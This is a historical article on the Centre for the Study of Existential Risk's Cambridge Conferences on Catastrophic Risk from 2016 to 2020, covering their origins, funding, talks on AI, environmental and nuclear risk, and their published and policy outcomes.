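# The Cambridge Conferences on Catastrophic Risk, 2016 to 2020

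## The centre behind the conferences and what they were meant to do

The Cambridge Conference on Catastrophic Risk is a series of meetings for people who study threats to humanity's survival. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a research centre at the University of Cambridge, held the first in December 2016, the second in April 2018 and the third in November 2020, and has continued the series since. The subjects included artificial intelligence, climate change, the loss of species, engineered diseases and volcanic eruptions. The speakers included AI researchers, climate physicists, an executive from an insurance broker and an official from NASA.

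According to CSER, the conferences exist to address problems in existential risk research and to build lasting connections with the other communities that contribute to it. Most of the published record comes from CSER, its funders or people it invited. This makes the second purpose harder to assess independently than the first, because anyone can watch and judge a recorded talk, but new connections are visible mainly to the organisers and the people who made them.

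### How CSER began

Hebden (2015), in *Playing with Technological Dominoes*, traces the centre to a taxi ride in Copenhagen in 2011. The philosopher Huw Price, on his way to a conference dinner, happened to share the cab with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer and co-founder of Skype. Tallinn told Price that he now spent much of his time trying to persuade people to take the dangers of AI seriously. Price later spoke to Martin Rees, the Astronomer Royal, at Cambridge. The two arranged for Tallinn to give a public lecture there, and when all three met they agreed to set up a centre. Its website went live in June 2012.

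AI brought the founders together, but they started with different views of it. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden and colleagues, 2023) points out that Rees's 2003 book on threats to humanity, *Our Final Century*, placed the best-known prophets of runaway machine intelligence at or beyond the edge of the "visionary fringe". Under Rees's influence, CSER soon took on synthetic biology, runaway climate change and geoengineering as well. CSER's *About us* page now lists biological risks, environmental risks, risks from AI, and the management of extreme technological risk in general.

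The founders also wanted to make the subject respectable. In a talk to AI researchers that the Future of Life Institute published, Tallinn recalled being persuaded in 2009 by Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky was an early writer on AI risk whose institute was outside both industry and academia, and almost nobody influential was listening to him. Tallinn concluded that the arguments needed backing from people with reputations, and Cambridge could supply it. He joked that CSER's main contribution had been an answer to the question "existential risks? says who?" Price told Hebden that the founders had deliberately filled the advisory board with eminent people, including Stephen Hawking, to counter any impression of "flakiness".

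CSER convened people before it became a research group. In April 2015, Hebden still described it as a network of people with no physical home. Its first postdoctoral researchers started that September, and the first conference took place fifteen months later.

### What the terms mean

*Working together to face humanity's greatest threats*, by Currie and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, uses the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of an existential risk as one that threatens the premature extinction of intelligent life from Earth, or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential. An asteroid like the one that ended the dinosaurs would fit the first half of the definition. Ó hÉigeartaigh, then CSER's executive director, gave the journalist Richard Sergay an example of the second: a nuclear war that leaves the planet so damaged that the survivors struggle to rebuild civilisation. Short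 summaries can easily omit this second half, as does the University of Cambridge's donor page, *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk*, which defines the term only as a threat to the existence of the species.

A global catastrophic risk is a risk of serious harm on a planetary scale. Existential risks are the worst of these, the ones from which the world could not recover. A pandemic as bad as the influenza of 1918, which killed about 50 million people, would be a global catastrophe but not an existential one, because the world recovered from that pandemic. The conferences used the broader term in their name, which let in people who study disasters but would not say they work on extinction.

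Field-building means enlarging or connecting a research community, as distinct from doing the research. In March 2015, for example, CSER held a seminar on experiments in which laboratories in the Netherlands and the United States had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could pass through the air between ferrets. Marc Lipsitch, a Harvard epidemiologist, had multiplied the small chance of an accidental release by the enormous number of deaths that might follow, and calculated an expected toll of at least 2,000 deaths for each year of such work in one laboratory. Derek Smith, a Cambridge biologist and co-author of one of the original studies, thought the work essential for judging how well vaccines would protect people and when to spend heavily on preparations such as stockpiling antiviral drugs. Lipsitch's calculation was research, while the seminar counted as field-building because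 he and Smith debated the question before an audience, some of whom might take it up themselves.

### The field before December 2016

Yudkowsky founded the oldest of the specialist organisations, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, in 2000. It first aimed to build safe advanced AI, but later turned to its dangers, and in 2012 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh give dates for six more: the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (2011), CSER and the Global Challenges Foundation (both 2012), a Global Survivability Institute at Kyoto University (2013), the Future of Life Institute (2014) and a group in Freiburg on the law and governance of existential risk (2016). These six were no more than about five years old when the first Cambridge conference met.

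Older communities around them each worked on a single hazard. Astronomers were tracking asteroids, nuclear policy experts had organisations such as the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, and other researchers specialised in disaster response or risk communication. Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh considered this expertise vital but thought its links to existential risk research were too weak. They say a key motive for the 2016 conference was to strengthen those links and broaden the research.

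An earlier meeting had put many of these specialists on one programme. The Global Catastrophic Risks Conference's *Lecture Abstracts* (2008) record talks held in Oxford from 17 to 20 July. David Morrison reported that the Spaceguard Survey, a search for asteroids that might hit the Earth, had catalogued more than 80% of the most dangerous ones, and that no global body had taken responsibility for deflecting them. Joseph Cirincione warned that a regional war with as few as 100 nuclear weapons could disturb the climate for a decade or more. Peter Taylor explained how insurers model catastrophes and why their methods would fall short for biotechnology. The economist Robin Hanson raised the idea of sanctuaries from which a few survivors could rebuild society.

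Some of the Oxford speakers looked for common features among the hazards. Jonathan Wiener called rare extreme events "tragedies of the uncommons". He argued that societies learn to manage recurring problems, such as pollution, but that an event without visible warning does little to motivate voters or governments. Others addressed the credibility problem that Tallinn would later try to solve. Steve Rayner argued that modern predictions of catastrophe, though based on science, keep the features of older prophecies of doom, including a moral demand for reform. James Hughes wanted researchers to recognise the biases of millennial thinking so that they could tell sound assessments from unsound ones.

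Much of the Oxford programme was organised by hazard, under headings such as "Hostile Acts" and "Nature". The 2016 Cambridge conference also gave each day to one area, but according to CSER's *CCCR 2016*, every day covered the same three questions: what researchers currently understand about the risk and how to reduce it; what they can learn from past attempts to engage universities, industry and government; and where the effort should go next. The last two are questions for an existing community reviewing its own work.

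CSER called that community the "xrisk ecosystem", a phrase of Tallinn's in which "xrisk" is short for existential risk. The announcement for 2016 defined it as researchers and others, inside and outside academia, who shared an interest in the serious hazards of powerful and beneficial new technologies. Tallinn uses "ecosystem" much as a technology investor would. In *Jaan Tallinn fireside chat 2018* (2018), an interview at a conference in San Francisco, Tallinn measured its growth in people, talent and money, and described a strategy, then about ten years old, of giving seed money to capable people who want to reduce existential risk and more to those who stay and become productive. By then Tallinn had supported between 10 and 20 organisations and projects to cultivate "diversity in the ecosystem".

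The existential risk researchers in this ecosystem were already close-knit. Tallinn had hoped that a Cambridge centre would provoke a useful rivalry with the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, but he told the AI researchers that the plan had failed because people in the two places felt too much like one community. If that is right, a conference could add less by introducing these researchers to one another than by connecting them with people outside the group. Their links to ecologists, lawyers, biosecurity experts and civil servants were weak, and these were the links Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh had in mind.

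### Two grants and three conferences

The Templeton World Charity Foundation paid for the two research projects to which the conferences belonged. According to the foundation's *Managing Extreme Technological Risk*, the first grant was worth $2,744,668 and ran from October 2015 to September 2018, with Price as director. The project started from the premise that the risks from new technology had received little serious scientific attention. The team would begin with a preliminary model of what studying and managing such risks requires, put parts of it into practice, and correct the model as they learned. CSER's *Managing Extreme Technological Risks* adds the project's hypothesis that researchers from many disciplines in one centre, with strong links to technologists and policymakers, would find things that separate groups had missed.

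CSER was to provide the foundation with scientific papers and practical results, such as best practices for reducing the risks, and to build a larger community. The grant summary includes a promise to "greatly expand" the number of scholars, technologists and policymakers who know about the problem. CSER had therefore committed itself to field-building before the first conference opened, and its later reports of a growing community were partly an account of how it had used the grant.

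The second grant, for A Science of Global Risk, came to $1,606,435 and ran from December 2019 to November 2022 under Rees. The Templeton World Charity Foundation's *A Science of Global Risk* treats the earlier project as a pilot and divides the new one into three strands: forecasting and modelling global risks, designing policies to manage them, and "growing the user community" for the research. CSER was to produce academic papers, policy reports, two books and material for the wider public. The summary of the first project suggests that AI might take the power to do catastrophic harm out of human hands altogether, while the second lists the malicious use of AI with pandemics and biodiversity loss. Two short summaries are weak evidence, but this change fits the move from "technological" to "global" risk in the titles.

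Both sums cover whole projects, and neither grant record gives the cost of a conference. The Future of Life Institute and the Hauser-Raspe Foundation made smaller contributions, as the table shows. The table draws on the 2016 page and on CSER's *CCCR 2018* and *Cambridge Conference on Catastrophic Risk 2020*. The 2016 dates and venue are from CRASSH, Cambridge's humanities research centre, and that year's title is from a University of Cambridge recording, *Session 2 Q&A* (2016). The four challenges of 2018 are from Rhodes's *Introduction to the 2018 Cambridge Conference on Catastrophic Risk* (2019).

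| Conference | Date | Place or format | Theme | Funders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 12–14 December | Clare College, Cambridge | "Managing Emerging Risks – Where Next?", with a day each on AI, the environment and bioengineering | Templeton World Charity Foundation; Future of Life Institute; Hauser-Raspe Foundation |
| 2018 | 17–18 April | Jesus College, Cambridge | Four challenges for the field: evaluation and impact, evidence, scope and focus, communication | Templeton World Charity Foundation; Hauser-Raspe Foundation (workshops) |
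| 2020 | 16–19 November | Online, by invitation | "2020 Hindsight: Our Final Century Revisited" | Templeton World Charity Foundation |

### What CSER claims, and how one could check it

In *About us*, CSER writes that it has fostered "a global, interdisciplinary community of people working to reduce existential risk". It credits its discussions, collaborations, media appearances, publications and workshops, and "especially" the Cambridge conferences, but gives no figures. Singling out the conferences is a strong claim, because they would have to have contributed more than CSER's workshops, of which there had been more than thirty. As evidence that it helped to establish the field of long-term AI safety, CSER instead cites a 2015 conference in Puerto Rico, which it helped to organise and which led to an open letter supporting research on safe and beneficial AI.

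Growth after 2016 would not be enough to show that the conferences had an effect, because rapid growth was already under way. CSER's announcement of the first conference described five years of it. For AI, Burden and colleagues credit Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and the success of deep learning, the training of large neural networks, with drawing in researchers and money.

Papers are the easiest result of the conferences to count, but a better measure is whether separate literatures moved closer together, since a paper presented at a conference may have been half-written before the invitation came. The 2016 conference contributed to a 2018 special issue of the journal *Futures*, and CSER listed twelve publications first when it reported in late 2018 on how it had advanced research and enlarged the community. *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (Jehn, Engler and colleagues,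 2025) analysed 3,437 documents by bibliographic coupling, which links two works when they cite the same sources, and found ten clusters of research. If the conferences connected the single-hazard communities, links between such clusters should have grown stronger after 2016, most of all among people who attended. Three of the review's nine authors work at CSER, though the data are public and others can repeat the analysis.

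New collaborations would be better evidence of the conferences' effect, because a conference can plausibly cause them. The relevant cases would be co-authors who both attended, had not published together before, and can confirm that they met there. The closest measure of "enlarging" the field would be how many attendees from outside existential risk research were still working on it five years later. Both measures require an attendance list and patient checking. Invitations complicate the count of newcomers, since organisers tend to invite people they already know about.

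Policy results are rarer and easier to trace. For example, Natalie Jones, Mark O'Brien and Thomas Ryan, whose paper appeared in the *Futures* issue, recommended a cross-party group in the UK Parliament to speak for future generations, and they launched one in January 2018. Whether the conference deserves credit depends on whether they would have launched the group without Cambridge, and they are the people to ask.

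Participant surveys are cheap to run, but they mostly measure whether people enjoyed themselves. They become useful when the questions are specific. CSER's claim could be quantified by asking each participant to name the people they met for the first time and, a year later, which of them they have worked with.

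## The 2016 conference: a day on AI and a volume of papers

The first conference was held at Clare College from 12 to 14 December 2016, with a day each on AI, the environment and bioengineering. Cambridge Global Food Security, a university research centre, advertised the meeting as opening with a session on how the different communities could better combine their work.

Most of the keynote speakers came from outside existential risk research. Of the thirteen that CSER names, only three represented CSER or the Future of Life Institute. The others included Claire Craig, director of science policy at the Royal Society, Tim Palmer, a climate physicist at Oxford, and Zabta Shinwari, secretary general of the Pakistan Academy of Sciences. CSER had therefore brought in the people it wanted to reach as speakers, though giving a keynote did not necessarily create a lasting link.

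In a call for papers that CRASSH published, the organisers invited graduate, early-career and mid-career researchers to apply to speak in interdisciplinary sessions on the second day. Abstracts of at least 500 words were due by 18 October. The organisers promised decisions by the end of that month, which left successful applicants about six weeks to prepare.

The conference clashed with the Society for Risk Analysis meeting in San Diego from 11 to 15 December, which many of the same people might have attended. GCRI's *SRA 2016 Annual Meeting* lists a session there on global catastrophic risk, with talks on nuclear winter and technology forecasting. MIRI, the institute that Yudkowsky founded, had people at both meetings, but CSER also hoped to attract risk analysts, and some of them were in California that week.

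### How AI safety became respectable

The AI day was titled "Machine Intelligence: Creating a Community for Beneficial AI". Victoria Krakovna, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute who had recently joined Google DeepMind to work on AI safety, gave a talk on the field's past, present and future. Beth Barnes, a participant, summarized the talk in *What can x-risk learn from established fields?* (Barnes, 2017), which CSER published on its website at the end of January. Barnes worked from notes and warned that some of them might be wrong.

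According to Barnes, leading AI researchers openly supported work on AI safety by 2016, whereas about five years earlier anyone who talked about it risked being thought a crackpot. Krakovna gave three reasons for the change. A meeting in Puerto Rico had brought the key people together in a relaxed setting. Its confidentiality rule had let them voice opinions they felt unable to express openly. And a concrete research agenda had tied worries about AI to technical problems in mainstream AI research.

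The programme in the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) illustrates how this worked. The participants met in San Juan from 2 to 5 January 2015, with no journalists present and a promise that nobody's remarks would be shared outside the meeting without permission. On both full days the organisers left more than two hours after lunch for free time and small groups on the beach. One session, "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", was about the possibility that AI would rapidly improve itself beyond human control. Its panel included Yudkowsky, who by Tallinn's account had reached almost nobody influential in 2009, and Shane Legg, a founder of DeepMind. The meeting produced the open letter and a list of research priorities.

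Krakovna had helped to bring about the success she was explaining. She was a local organiser in Puerto Rico and sat on the organising committee of the Cambridge conference, which her institute helped to fund. CSER had supported the Puerto Rico meeting. Her explanation may still be right, but it gives most of the credit to things that organisers can control. Bostrom's book, the success of deep learning and money were also drawing people to the subject in those years. Anthony Aguirre, another founder of the Future of Life Institute, said in its podcast *FLI 2016* (2016), released two weeks after the Cambridge conference, that the institute's grants had made an enormous difference because the field had been so short of funding and talent.

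In the podcast, Krakovna called the Puerto Rico conference very influential, but she also credited the safety workshops that mainstream researchers had helped to organise at major AI conferences during 2016. Those workshops fit the advice she gave in Cambridge, which was to keep talking informally to individual researchers and to present safety work where AI researchers already publish.

She also recommended a "portfolio" approach, which Barnes's notes describe as different organisations trying different tactics in the hope that at least one succeeds. In the podcast, Krakovna applied the idea to research, saying that teams should start from different assumptions, since some will hopefully be right. The papers she praised that year were varied, with one on how a machine could learn what people want and another on designing a system so that it has no incentive to avoid being switched off. The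 case for variety is stronger for research than for tactics. A failed line of research mainly wastes the time and money spent on it, while one group's alarming publicity can undermine another group's quiet conversations with the same AI researchers.

It is hard to credit the Cambridge AI day with any growth in the AI safety community after December 2016, because a larger event followed within weeks. In early January 2017, the Future of Life Institute held the sequel to its Puerto Rico conference at Asilomar in California. CSER (2017) reported that all three of its founders gave talks or joined panels there, and that more than 1,500 people had signed the resulting 23 principles for beneficial AI by the end of the month.

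Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales, also spoke on AI in Cambridge, and CSER released his talk as a video, *The Limits of AI* (2017). In February 2016 he had published a sceptical paper, *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), which shows his views that year but may not reflect what he said in the talk. In the paper he argued, among other things, that thinking faster is not the same as being more intelligent, since a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess. Human intelligence also depends on years of experience and training, and Walsh doubted that a faster processor could replace them.

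Yampolskiy (2017) pointed out in *The Singularity May Be Near* that Walsh did not deny that AI could surpass people. Walsh doubted that there would be runaway growth, in which each improvement makes the next one come faster. Yampolskiy had made similar arguments, but leaned towards thinking that such growth would happen. Evidence that AI's contributions to AI research make progress keep accelerating would count against Walsh's position. The great advances in AI since 2016 do not refute it on their own.

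### Lessons from insurers, conservationists and marketers

Barnes devoted most of the account to other fields and drew six "action points" from them. The first came from Rowan Douglas of the insurance broker Willis Towers Watson, who spoke about reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers. Douglas said that computer models of catastrophes revived a struggling industry in the 1990s, and that prices came to follow the models closely. When modellers revised their estimate of how quickly hurricanes lose energy over the US coast, prices soon changed. Prices did not change after very expensive disasters in 2011, because losses of that size were within the range the models allowed for.

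Barnes saw this as a case where risk had been quantified although people had thought it impossible, and as a reason to look for other places where insurance could reduce risk. If researchers had to insure dangerous experiments, for example, the premium would give them a reason to make the work safer. But modellers can check their estimates against hurricanes that come every year, while Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh stress that existential risks are very rare or unprecedented, so there is little data about them. No insurer could pay out after an extinction, either. The method looks more useful for laboratory accidents, or for the damage that solar storms do to power grids, another example Barnes mentions.

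The conservation lecture covered a $250 million research effort to find out why salmon were declining in the Snake River, in the north-western United States. The researchers concluded that removing dams would not be enough to save the fish, but publicity and later investment still focused on dams. Barnes took this as a warning that scientific consensus can be wasted if nobody communicates it well.

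A speaker on biodiversity cited a study of how people cooperate to avoid a tipping point. It found that uncertainty about where the tipping point lay harmed cooperation much more than uncertainty about how bad the consequences would be. Barnes concluded that campaigners should present clear thresholds, "even if they're completely artificial". This is the weakest of the six points, because critics could expose an invented threshold, and a field that had only just escaped a reputation for crankiness had more to lose from that than most fields.

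Marketing came up repeatedly. One audience member suggested that people seeking money for climate research should find out who makes the funding decision and show that person what climate change could do to their home town. Someone who had worked at the media company BuzzFeed told Barnes that its writers would draft about 70 headlines for a story, pick the best few and test them on readers. Barnes expected some colleagues to find such techniques manipulative, but pointed out that researchers could use the same tests to find the explanation that gives people the most accurate understanding.

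Barnes therefore recommended that organisers collect as much data as possible on which ways of communicating work with which groups, including surveys before and after any workshop meant to change people's opinions. Such surveys at Clare College could have shown whether the conference made the ecologists more worried about AI, or the AI researchers more worried about ecosystems. CSER's (2017) overview of that winter's work put the conference first, ahead of several workshops and a Wired UK front page, but gave no figures on what participants had learned or whether they had changed their minds.

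### Fourteen papers, none of them mainly about AI safety

The conference's most lasting product was the 2018 special issue of *Futures*, which Currie edited. CSER counts fifteen papers in the issue: fourteen articles and an introduction by Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh. It says "many" of them began as conference presentations but doesn't specify which.

Specific evidence links about five of the articles to talks at the conference. CSER says elsewhere that Shahar Avin and five colleagues presented *Classifying Global Catastrophic Risks* in 2016, and Barnes's notes cover a paper on representing future generations. Jo Husbands, a biosecurity specialist at the US National Academies, and Craig wrote articles with nearly the same titles as their talks listed in CSER's *Videos from our 2016 Conference now online* (2017). The match is looser for the ecologist Peter Kareiva, who spoke about avoiding the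 extinction of species and then co-wrote an article on the collapse of ecosystems. The other nine articles, on subjects from supervolcanoes to the resilience of Korean cities, may have come from the contributed sessions or from authors who joined later.

Several contributors wanted to change what the field studied. According to the editors, researchers usually focused on "knock-out" events, such as asteroid impacts, pandemics and the arrival of artificial superintelligence. Hin-Yan Liu, Kristian Lauta and Matthijs Maas wrote instead about "boring apocalypses", in which a civilisation declines through slow, interlocking failures. Kareiva and Valerie Carranza argued that the greatest environmental danger is people's ignorance of how stresses on ecosystems reinforce one another.

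Avin and colleagues offered a way to study sudden and slow disasters together. They sorted scenarios by the critical system that fails, the way the harm spreads, and the reason people fail to prevent or contain it. A volcanic eruption and a crop disease are very different hazards, but both could cut off the food supply, and a government that stored food or found substitutes would be better prepared for either. With this scheme, researchers can look for weaknesses that many disasters share without knowing which disaster is most likely.

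Other articles took up the communication problems Barnes had noticed. Craig wrote that politicians fear failing to act when they should, while scientists fear reporting a result that turns out to be wrong. Husbands discussed biological research that others could misuse. She proposed that scientists treat addressing this danger as part of their general responsibility, like avoiding plagiarism, and thought this would lead them to help solve the problem.

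AI safety filled a third of the conference, but none of the fourteen articles is mainly about it. The closest is by Christine Aicardi and colleagues, who worked on the ethics of the Human Brain Project, a large European research programme. They called the growing speculation about general AI "somewhat premature" and thought it distracted people from the social and ethical problems of the specialised AI already in use. Their first point depends on forecasts, but the harms of specialised AI would need attention even if general AI arrived.

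The editors accepted the warning that too much attention to some risks can hide others. They replied that considering different risks "needn't be a zero-sum game", since one field can include abrupt and slow catastrophes, near-term threats and theoretical scenarios. They added that work on present technology can help with later dangers, because it builds habits of public debate and brings the right experts in early. This argument is persuasive about knowledge and institutions but less so about money and time, because a grant spent on one risk is not available for another, and the conference itself had only three days.

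The AI day may have led to work published elsewhere, even though the *Futures* issue contained no AI safety articles. Krakovna had urged safety researchers to publish at mainstream machine-learning conferences, and anyone who followed that advice would have had little reason to write for *Futures*. But the ecologists and lawyers who read the issue would have found little about the technical work she described. The editors left open how broad the field should be, and CSER made that question one of the main subjects of the 2018 conference.

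### From a paper to a parliamentary group

*Representation of future generations in United Kingdom policy-making* (Jones, O'Brien and Ryan, 2018) had the clearest practical result of the *Futures* articles. It examined how Singapore, Finland, Hungary, Israel, Scotland and Wales had tried to represent people not yet born, and why some of the institutions had lasted while others had failed or been abolished. One answer was that bodies with too much power tended to disappear after the next election, while less ambitious ones survived. Barnes found this surprising enough to make it the last action point.

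Their recommendations for the UK began with the cross-party group, an informal body with no power to make law. They also wanted ministers to be required to describe the long-term risks of each government bill in its explanatory note, and a panel of experts to advise on policy. A formal select committee would follow once there was enough political support.

The All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations launched in January 2018, shortly before the article appeared, but it had been active before then. The group's *Long Term Artificial Intelligence Risks* describes a panel in July 2017 as "the second meeting". The journal article therefore cannot have prompted the group. The authors did not get the idea at the conference either, since by December 2016 they already had the findings that Barnes wrote down. The conference could have helped in smaller ways, by giving them an audience,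 useful criticism or an introduction to someone in Westminster. But Rees, who chaired the July panel, was a member of the House of Lords and a founder of CSER, and the authors might well have reached him without the conference.

The panel gave parliamentarians a fuller argument about AI than *Futures* gave its readers. Edward Felten, a former White House technology official, expected AI to remain a collection of specialised systems and worried that people would build systems too complex to understand or secure. Joanna Bryson of the University of Bath doubted there would be an intelligence explosion, because computation takes time, space and energy. Bostrom disagreed with both about AI's prospects. He saw a real chance of general AI within a few decades and thought far too little money was going into keeping it under control.

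Avin, speaking for CSER, asked where governments could intervene. He thought algorithms would be very hard to regulate because ideas spread so easily. He considered computer hardware a better target because a few countries held much more of it than others, though governments knew very little about what any particular machine was used for. Governments could also regulate the data that AI systems learn from, or influence how AI engineers are trained and employed.

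The group later turned to legislation. *Lessons for a UK Future Generations Bill (2019)*, a paper of advice for its members, recommended following a Welsh law of 2015. In October 2019 the group's co-chair, Lord Bird, used the research to draft a bill, which he introduced in the House of Lords. The conference at Clare College, almost three years before, was at most one early influence on the bill among several.

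## The 2018 conference: the field examines its own methods

CSER held its second conference at Jesus College, Cambridge, on 17 and 18 April 2018. It invited about eighty people, who heard talks in the mornings and chose between two workshops each afternoon.

The 2016 conference covered AI and ecosystems on separate days. The 2018 organisers built the programme around four problems that researchers face whatever hazard they study: how to evaluate risks and the impact of work on them, how to find evidence, which risks to focus on, and how to communicate them. CSER says the conference built on recommendations from the first one. According to *Cambridge Conference on Catastrophic Risk (CCCR) 2018* (2018), a notice from IIASA, a research institute near Vienna, many of these problems also arise in other fields, so the organisers brought existential risk researchers together with outsiders they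 could learn from. The final goal was to explore how to set up a new interdisciplinary sub-field for extreme technological risks.

### Evaluation, scope and communication

CSER's *Lecture videos our 2018 conference* contains eleven recordings, including a talk by Matthew Rendall on discounting, the practice of giving a harm less weight the later it comes. The choice of discount rate matters greatly for existential risk. At 3% a year, a death a century from now counts for about a nineteenth of a death today, and a death five centuries from now counts for less than a two-millionth. A government that discounted lives at that rate would have almost no reason to prevent an extinction in the year 2500.

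Silja Vöneky spoke about how international law evaluates existential risks. Both titles concern how seriously to take a risk. The theme also covered impact, and after the 2016 conference Barnes had asked organisers to measure whether their efforts worked. Stefan Hochrainer-Stigler, whom IIASA sent to advise on impact assessment, may have come closer to addressing that question.

In *Sexy vs Unsexy catastrophic risks* (2019), the lawyer Karin Kuhlemann argued that "sexy" risks get more money and airtime, while people neglect "unsexy" ones because they are complex and creep up slowly. In *Complexity, creeping normalcy and conceit* (2019), she named human overpopulation as the most neglected of all. Neglect is a good reason to examine a risk, but it doesn't show that the risk is large, so Kuhlemann would need separate evidence that population growth could cause a global catastrophe.

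Peter Ho, a senior adviser at the Singapore government's Centre for Strategic Futures, spoke on the communication panel. In *Risk Communication in the Real World*, Ho (2018) described "black elephants", dangers that everyone can see but nobody wants to deal with, and about which people feign surprise when disaster comes. One example was the 2011 flooding in Thailand, which cost $46 billion by the World Bank's estimate and halted factories that supplied Toyota and Canon. Floods are common along the Chao Phraya river, yet insurers had not modelled the hazard.

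Douglas had told the 2016 conference that insurers' models allowed for losses as large as those of 2011. Both accounts can be true if the worldwide total stayed within the models' range while the losses in one country surprised insurers. But researchers who want to copy the insurance industry should not assume that it has modelled every large hazard.

Ho argued that a country has to agree that a big risk exists before it will pay to reduce it, so such risks are not mainly a matter for actuaries. The Dutch have spent billions on flood defences since the catastrophic flood of 1953, and Ho thought few of them would object. Ho accepted that a crisis is a damaging way to reach such agreement, and that in the case of extinction the agreement would come too late. The alternative was public discussion, perhaps starting from a national list of risks like Britain's, but this depends on trust, and Ho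 cited a survey that put global trust in government at 43%.

Alexandra Freeman, who ran a Cambridge centre on communicating risk and evidence, was more concerned about the power of the communicator. In *Communicating (Existential) Risks Responsibly (CCCR2018)* (Freeman, 2019), she pointed out that framing and graphics can make the same number seem large or small. She suggested a "risk ladder", which places a rare event beside more familiar ones, though her centre was only beginning to study it. Her aim of giving a realistic view is incompatible with the artificial thresholds that Barnes had recommended.

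### Estimating the risk of something that has never happened

Seth Baum, co-founder and director of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute in the United States, spoke about evidence in *Making the Most of Limited Evidence In Global Catastrophic Risk Analysis (CCCR2018)* (Baum, 2019). He noted that global civilisation has never been destroyed, so analysts have no past cases to count and must use precursor events, analogous events, knowledge of general processes, and expert judgement.

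Nuclear war is the easier of Baum's two examples because it has precursors. Baum and colleagues had modeled its probability by separating the routes to war and drawing on a long list of near misses. One route is a false alarm. An analyst could estimate its contribution by multiplying the number of serious false alarms each year by the chance that leaders believe one and the chance that they then launch. Records help with the first number but much less with the last. The analyst can try different values for the last number to see how much the answer changes, a technique called sensitivity analysis, and study that number next if the change is large.

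Baum also pointed to theories of "zero-fail" data, meaning records that contain no failures. Nuclear war between two nuclear-armed states has such a record, since none occurred in the 69 years between the first Soviet bomb test in 1949 and the conference. If the chance of war had been a constant 4.3% a year, the chance of getting through those years without one would have been only about one in twenty, so the record is evidence against an annual chance much higher than that. But it barely helps distinguish an annual chance of 1% from one in a million, and a 1% annual chance makes war more likely than not over a century. Even a good estimate of the chance of war would not show whether a war would lead to a global catastrophe, which Baum (2019), in *The Challenge of Analyzing Global Catastrophic Risks*, tends to define as the collapse of modern global civilisation.

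The other example was artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. In 2018 nobody had built AGI, so there were not even any safe years to count. Researchers had to rely on analogies, general reasoning and the judgement of experts who disagreed. In another paper, Baum and colleagues tried to quantify a disagreement about AI between Bostrom and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. They broke it into three statements, converted each man's views into probabilities, and then assigned their own probability to each man being right.

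The last step is a weakness because the final figure depends heavily on what the analyst already believed. Suppose one expert's views imply a 50% chance of catastrophe and the other's imply 10%. An analyst who thinks the first expert is three times as likely to be right gets 40%, while one who thinks the second is three times as likely to be right gets 20%. The method is still useful for locating a disagreement.

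Baum's most practical point was that people often don't need a detailed risk calculation to make a decision. Suppose a safeguard costs £1 million and would halve the chance of a disaster that would cost £1 trillion. The safeguard is worth buying if the chance of the disaster is above two in a million. One expert might put that chance at one in a hundred and another at one in a hundred thousand, but both should buy the safeguard because both estimates are above the threshold.

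Baum's work on asteroids considers the risk that a nuclear-armed state might mistake an asteroid impact for an attack and start a war. Nobody knows how likely that is, but astronomers can prevent it by spotting the asteroid in advance and warning governments. They also have other reasons to look for asteroids.

This reasoning works best for measures with few downsides. Slowing down AI development would delay benefits, so it matters a great deal whether the chance of catastrophe is 10% or one in a million. A funder choosing between AI and nuclear war also needs some idea of which risk is larger or easier to reduce. Anyone who treats extinction as an almost unlimited loss will find that nearly every precaution passes the test, so the test no longer helps them decide.

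Simon Beard, a researcher at CSER, wanted to improve estimates of existential risk for cases where people do need them. *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments (CCCR2018)* (Beard, 2019) compared ways of making these estimates. Its recommendations included ranking the methods, making more use of formal procedures for collecting expert opinion, and stating how much confidence each estimate deserves.

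### AI without a day of its own

None of the published talks has AI in its title. Apart from Baum's example, AI came up in *Risk Innovation*, a talk by Andrew Maynard, who directed a laboratory on the subject at Arizona State University. Maynard grouped AI with autonomous vehicles and gene editing as areas whose risks and benefits often lie outside conventional frameworks. He wanted organisations to combine imagination with academic rigour when thinking about such risks. He described this as more a mindset than a methodology, which makes it hard to test.

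CSER was still working on AI. Its *Six Month Report* (2018) lists a publication on the malicious use of AI among the centre's achievements for the months around the conference. In July 2018 CSER researchers led a workshop in Munich on decision theory and AI. In January 2019 they helped to run a safety workshop at a leading AI conference, where, according to CSER (2019), researchers presented more than 20 papers. Krakovna had recommended this approach on the AI day in 2016.

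AI safety researchers therefore had less need to present technical work at a general conference on catastrophe. At the 2018 conference they could still discuss evidence with people who study nuclear war or melting ice, but a researcher with two days to spare might well have preferred a meeting of AI specialists.

### What the organisers and a guest made of it

Beard and Rhodes wrote the conference report, with contributions from six CSER colleagues. It came out between October 2019 and January 2020, about a year and a half after the meeting. In the published summary, they judge that the conference helped CSER work on practical challenges, identify what it was doing well, and establish and maintain connections with other communities. The summary gives no examples of these connections. Beard and Rhodes both had a stake in the judgment, since Rhodes had introduced the conference and Beard had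 spoken at it.

Singapore may be an example of such a connection. In September 2018, five months after Ho's talk, CSER and Ho's centre helped to organise workshops there on existential risk, foresight and AI. CSER (2018) reported that the workshops helped to "consolidate" its relationship with the Singaporean government. The word suggests that the relationship already existed, in which case Ho's invitation may have resulted from it.

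Kathryn Brimblecombe-Fox, an Australian painter whose work deals with existential risk and military drones, found the discussion deep, open and, despite its morbid subject, reassuring. In the communication workshop she said she was not an expert, but she hoped her paintings would provoke questions and lead people to do their own research. Afterwards Margaret Boden, a cognitive scientist who advised CSER, came over to talk to her. Brimblecombe-Fox also met Rees and Tallinn.

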